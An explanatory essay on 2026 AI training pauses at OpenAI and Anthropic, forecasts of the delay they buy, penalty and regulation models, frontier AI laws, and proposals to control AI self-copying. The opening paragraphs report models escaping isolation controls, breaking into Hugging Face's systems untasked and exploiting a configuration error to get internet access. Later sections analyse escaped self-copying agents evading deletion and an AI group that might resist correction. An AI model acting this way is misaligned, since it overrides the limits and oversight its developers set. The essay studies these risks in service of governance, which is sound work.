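In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without a binding agreement. OpenAI's first pause followed a security failure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence that the next model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company paused frontier training and moved resources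 to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI had paused training for the second time in three months. The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had resumed by 24 October, after a security overhaul. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls the company now uses from training to release.

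Between the two pauses, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This shortage gave it a commercial reason to train less, which makes it harder to judge how much it would have sacrificed by pausing.

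Anthropic acted in November without an incident to prompt it. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable.

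Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding.

### How much time these measures buy

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have estimated how far such measures would postpone more powerful AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the delay from the first three measures in this table, and Larsen and Dean estimate the delay from the last:

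| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
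| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power | Rapid self-reinforcing AI progress | About a year |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. The waiting periods do more because they apply to every new model, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

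Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm the project's estimates. Lifland also stresses the large uncertainty and thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. But the estimates suggest that even the 60-day wait would give people little extra time to correct AI systems. If a new generation appears every three months, 126 days is less than a generation and a half.

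### The case for and against acting alone

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland's estimate is right, a company that delays pretraining alone may give up a good part of its lead and slow dangerous capabilities by less than a week. But it may lose less of its lead than Amodei suggests, since its research continues. In either case, the best argument for the delay is that Anthropic could use the six weeks to work on security, which could make its next model harder to steal even if the rest of the industry carries on as before.

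A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) put the argument against stopping altogether in numbers. Suppose a developer thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it leads the race and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 points. That reasoning is valid, but the rival may have equally good reasons to trust itself. Both will then race, even if they agree that a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%.

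Another commenter asked whether outsiders could tell a real pause from a convenient one. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to use its computers for later stages of training. Someone replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure might deter an outright lie, but rivals deciding whether to slow down too would need better evidence.

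Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the "Race to the Top" more broadly. If the best safety practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the good that Anthropic does by spreading them may not make up for speeding up the race.

Lifland would go much further than Amodei. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He does want the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

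Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. A slowdown in the United States alone would probably not provide even a year or two, because Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. To gain more time, the United States would have to slow China down, reach an agreement with it, or give up the lead.

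### Penalties for taking risks

A government can also change the payoffs so that developers don't have to trust each other. In the game above, a developer gains 2 by taking risks if its rival is safe and 1 if its rival is risky, so an expected penalty above 2 makes safety the better choice whatever the rival does.

The fine has to be above 5 if inspectors catch 40% of risk-takers, and above 20 if they catch only 10%. If they catch 40% but also mistakenly punish 10% of safe developers, the fine has to be above about 6.7 instead of 5, because only the difference between the two rates discourages risk.

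A smaller penalty can still lead some developers to choose safety. Suppose many developers meet at random and the more successful practice spreads. If the expected penalty is 1.5, being safe or taking risks does better when most others do the opposite, so the population settles at half safe and half risky. For any expected penalty $x$ between 1 and 2, the safe share settles at $x - 1$. If the expected penalty is below 1, safe developers disappear.

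A company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns, so a small firm may take a dangerous risk if the possible reward is worth more than all it could lose. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody could collect a fine at all. Penalties therefore need to apply to dangerous conduct before it causes harm.

### When regulation helps and when it does harm

In "To Regulate or Not" (2020), the computer scientist The Anh Han and three colleagues studied when such rules are worthwhile. In their model, developers race for a prize and tend to copy those who do better, so the more successful practice spreads by selection. Unsafe developers work $s$ times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability $r$ of a setback in which it loses everything.

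When the race is short, the prize matters more than any income along the way. Two unsafe developers reach it $s$ times sooner than two safe ones but keep it with probability $1-r$. Per unit of time, everyone does better by being safe if

$$s(1-r) < 1$$

Safety may not spread even then. Suppose that half of all developers are safe. A safe developer loses to every unsafe rival and beats half its safe ones, so it wins a quarter of its races. An unsafe developer beats every safe rival and half the unsafe ones, so it comes first in three-quarters of its races. Safety then spreads only if

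$$3s(1-r) < 1$$

Rules help when the first condition holds and the second doesn't. The table shows the probability of a setback at which this happens:

| Speed of unsafe development | Rules do harm | Rules help | Rules are needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Below 33% | 33–78% | Above 78% |
| 2 times | Below 50% | 50–83% | Above 83% |
| 4 times | Below 75% | 75–92% | Above 92% |

Rules do harm when the risk is low because they slow useful innovation. When the risk is very high, developers learn to avoid it without rules. In longer races, where steady income matters more, Han and colleagues found conditions in which people should encourage developers to take more risks.

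These thresholds are far too high for dangerous AI, because "harm" here means lower average payoffs for the developers, who bear the cost of their own failures. If an unsafe developer worked at double speed and its failure also cost the public nine times the value of the prize, rules would be worthwhile from a risk of 5% instead of 50%. Developers would ignore the public's losses, so they would become careful on their own only when the risk reached 83%, as before. Matching rules to the risk still makes sense, since a rule that suits a system able to attack power grids could be a waste of effort for one that sorts photographs.

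Later models compare different kinds of rules. In "Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives" (2021), Han and colleagues found that punishment could reduce innovation through over-regulation, while rewards for safe developers avoided this problem. Their 2022 paper on voluntary safety commitments modelled a rule that punishes only developers who promise to be safe and then break the promise. This worked well in short races, even where punishing every risk-taker would do harm. Developers have published safety policies that resemble these commitments, but the policies allow companies to revise their promises.

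Regulators need good incentives too. "Trust AI Regulation?", a 2024 paper by Alalawi and colleagues, models users, developers and regulators together. In its model, effective regulation can spread if governments reward regulators for doing their job well, or if users trust AI systems only when the regulator is effective. A penalty that restrains the leader in an AI race may not restrain those behind. In the 2026 experiment in which people played such a race, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

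### Current laws

Most current laws on frontier AI require openness more than caution:

| Law | Start of main duties | What it requires of leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
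| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents |

The fines are small compared with what is at stake. The RAISE Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which even the smallest of these companies earns in less than 18 hours. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. If regulators caught 40% of violations, the expected fine would be at most four or five days' revenue, which a developer might accept in exchange for a month's lead over its rivals.

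These laws can still support an agreement. Published frameworks, incident reports and audits expose cheating sooner, which makes it easier for rivals to trust each other. They also give customers, insurers and courts information to act on.

Amodei wants federal law to go further. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they carelessly caused. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough alone. Lifland supports the power to block models, although he expects disputes over its use because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

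### Controlling which AI systems may be copied

Penalties leave developers free to decide what to copy, a freedom Müller and colleagues would remove. They want central control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", in the words of their announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Their reason is that imperfect control favours systems that escape it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

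Imperfect control can still work if it keeps AI systems from multiplying. Suppose an escaped agent makes 20 copies, and defenders delete some of them before they can copy themselves. If defenders delete 90%, two survive and the population doubles each generation. If they delete 96%, an average of 0.8 survive and the lineage dies out. Vaccination can likewise end an outbreak without reaching everyone.

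Müller and colleagues are right that evolution can undo this. While the lineage is dying out, a copy may arise that defenders catch only 90% of the time, and its descendants will spread. But tighter control leaves fewer opportunities for that. At a 96% catch rate, an escaped agent's lineage averages about five agents, including itself. At 99%, the average is 1.25. Imperfect control is therefore still worth having, although agents that can deliberately redesign themselves may need far fewer attempts to evade it than bacteria do.

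Rana and Singh propose a way to decide which systems need such control. An assessor would look for five properties:

- the system can create new copies or instances of itself
- its prompts, memories, tools or other traits persist in later versions
- it can change, for example by rewriting its code or merging with other models
- some versions do better than others, whether at earning money or at avoiding removal
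- it has access to the outside world, for example through web browsers or cloud computing

Developers of high-impact agents would also keep lineage records of which prompts, memories and model parts each version inherited. If an agent proved deceptive, they could find its relatives.

Their conditions for release are stricter. An agent couldn't acquire its own cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. Each version would carry a digital signature that its developer could withdraw. Before release, each version would have to pass tests showing that people could still shut it down in unfamiliar situations.

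Rana and Singh offer few numerical thresholds, and many ordinary products already have several of the five properties. A customer-service agent may remember past conversations, use a browser and get copied if it sells well. Regulators would still have to decide which combinations are dangerous and how much copying is too much. The release conditions are easier to apply. For example, if cloud companies ran only agents with valid signatures, a developer could stop a faulty version in many places at once. But this wouldn't stop an agent on a private computer whose owner ignored the rules.

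### An AI Leviathan and a singleton

People may be too slow to police millions of AI agents. Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", a large group of cooperating AI agents that would restrain selfish ones, much as a state restrains violent citizens. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book *Leviathan*, which argued that people need a common power to save them from constant conflict. The cooperating agents could watch for unauthorised copying day and night and respond within seconds.

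The proposal depends on the character of the agents in the group. If they were copies of one model, a trick that deceived one would probably deceive them all. If they were different, some might side with the agents they were supposed to restrain. The group would also have to be stronger than any rival, so people might be unable to correct it if it began to serve its own interests. People can reduce this danger by keeping control of its computers and electricity while they still can, but rival groups might then accuse whoever held that control of using the Leviathan for themselves.

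Bostrom's singleton is a world order with one decision-making authority at the top, able to prevent challenges to itself. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, a single AI system, or a set of global rules with reliable enforcement. In "The Future of Human Evolution", he argued that controlling evolution in the long run would require a singleton, because if some groups limited their own growth to protect what they valued, others could refuse and outgrow them.

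A singleton could allow competition but tax activities that only help their owners expand, and use the money to support ones that people value. For example, if making music put a mind at a 5% disadvantage, a subsidy could offset that disadvantage. Firms and AI systems would still compete, but they would no longer have to give up music to survive.

### Whether control is possible

Carlsmith doubts that anyone can fully prevent the wrong kind of competition. To do so, an authority would have to foresee dangerous rivals, keep its own values from drifting and settle its internal conflicts. Selection would also continue inside it, even if it were a world government that had ended competition between countries. Departments would compete for budgets, and officials or AI systems that were good at pleasing their superiors would rise.

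An authority could control some systems more easily than others. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, which inspectors can find. Smaller models can run on a laptop, and people have already downloaded many of them. If better methods let a laptop do what now takes a data centre, the authority would have to watch private computers too, or accept that it could no longer control every system.

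### Whether control is desirable

An authority that controlled all AI copying would decide who could use much of the world's labour and, eventually, much of its military power. Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that no longer depend on people. That worry is especially relevant here, because a ruler with loyal AI systems might not need soldiers or officials, who can refuse orders.

A central authority can also make its mistakes permanent. If ten independent governments each have a 10% chance of adopting a disastrous policy, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. If the damage stays local, the other governments can learn from it, and all ten almost certainly won't make the same mistake. With only one government, everyone faces a 10% chance of disaster and has no example elsewhere to learn from. But if one government's mistake would release AI systems that spread everywhere,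 ten governments are much more dangerous than one. The case for central control is therefore strongest for harms that spread and can't be reversed, such as those from self-copying agents, and much weaker for harms such as flattery, which different countries could tackle in different ways.

Control can also prevent useful experiments. Carlsmith compares the danger to guilds and monopolies that keep newcomers out, and warns of a world that stops exploring and learning. A regulator that had approved only the AI systems of 2024 might have kept out some dangerous successors, but also some more honest ones. People who favour central control tend to imagine their preferred version of it, but the version they get could be incompetent or tyrannical.

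Checks on the authority can reduce these dangers. Several countries could each hold a veto over new rules, courts could hear appeals, and the authority's powers could expire unless voters renewed them. But every veto and appeal slows the authority down, and its powers might expire just as a dangerous system appeared. An authority with the complete control that Müller and colleagues recommend would be the hardest to restrain.

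Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures probably require considerable control over competition, at least to stop agents that value only growth. This control would be less intrusive if an authority could identify precisely what it had to stop. To enforce a ban on agents that copy themselves without permission, it would need to monitor how AI systems spread, but could leave companies free to compete over everything else. To keep out every system with the wrong values, it would have to inspect the values of every new AI system and decide which were acceptable.
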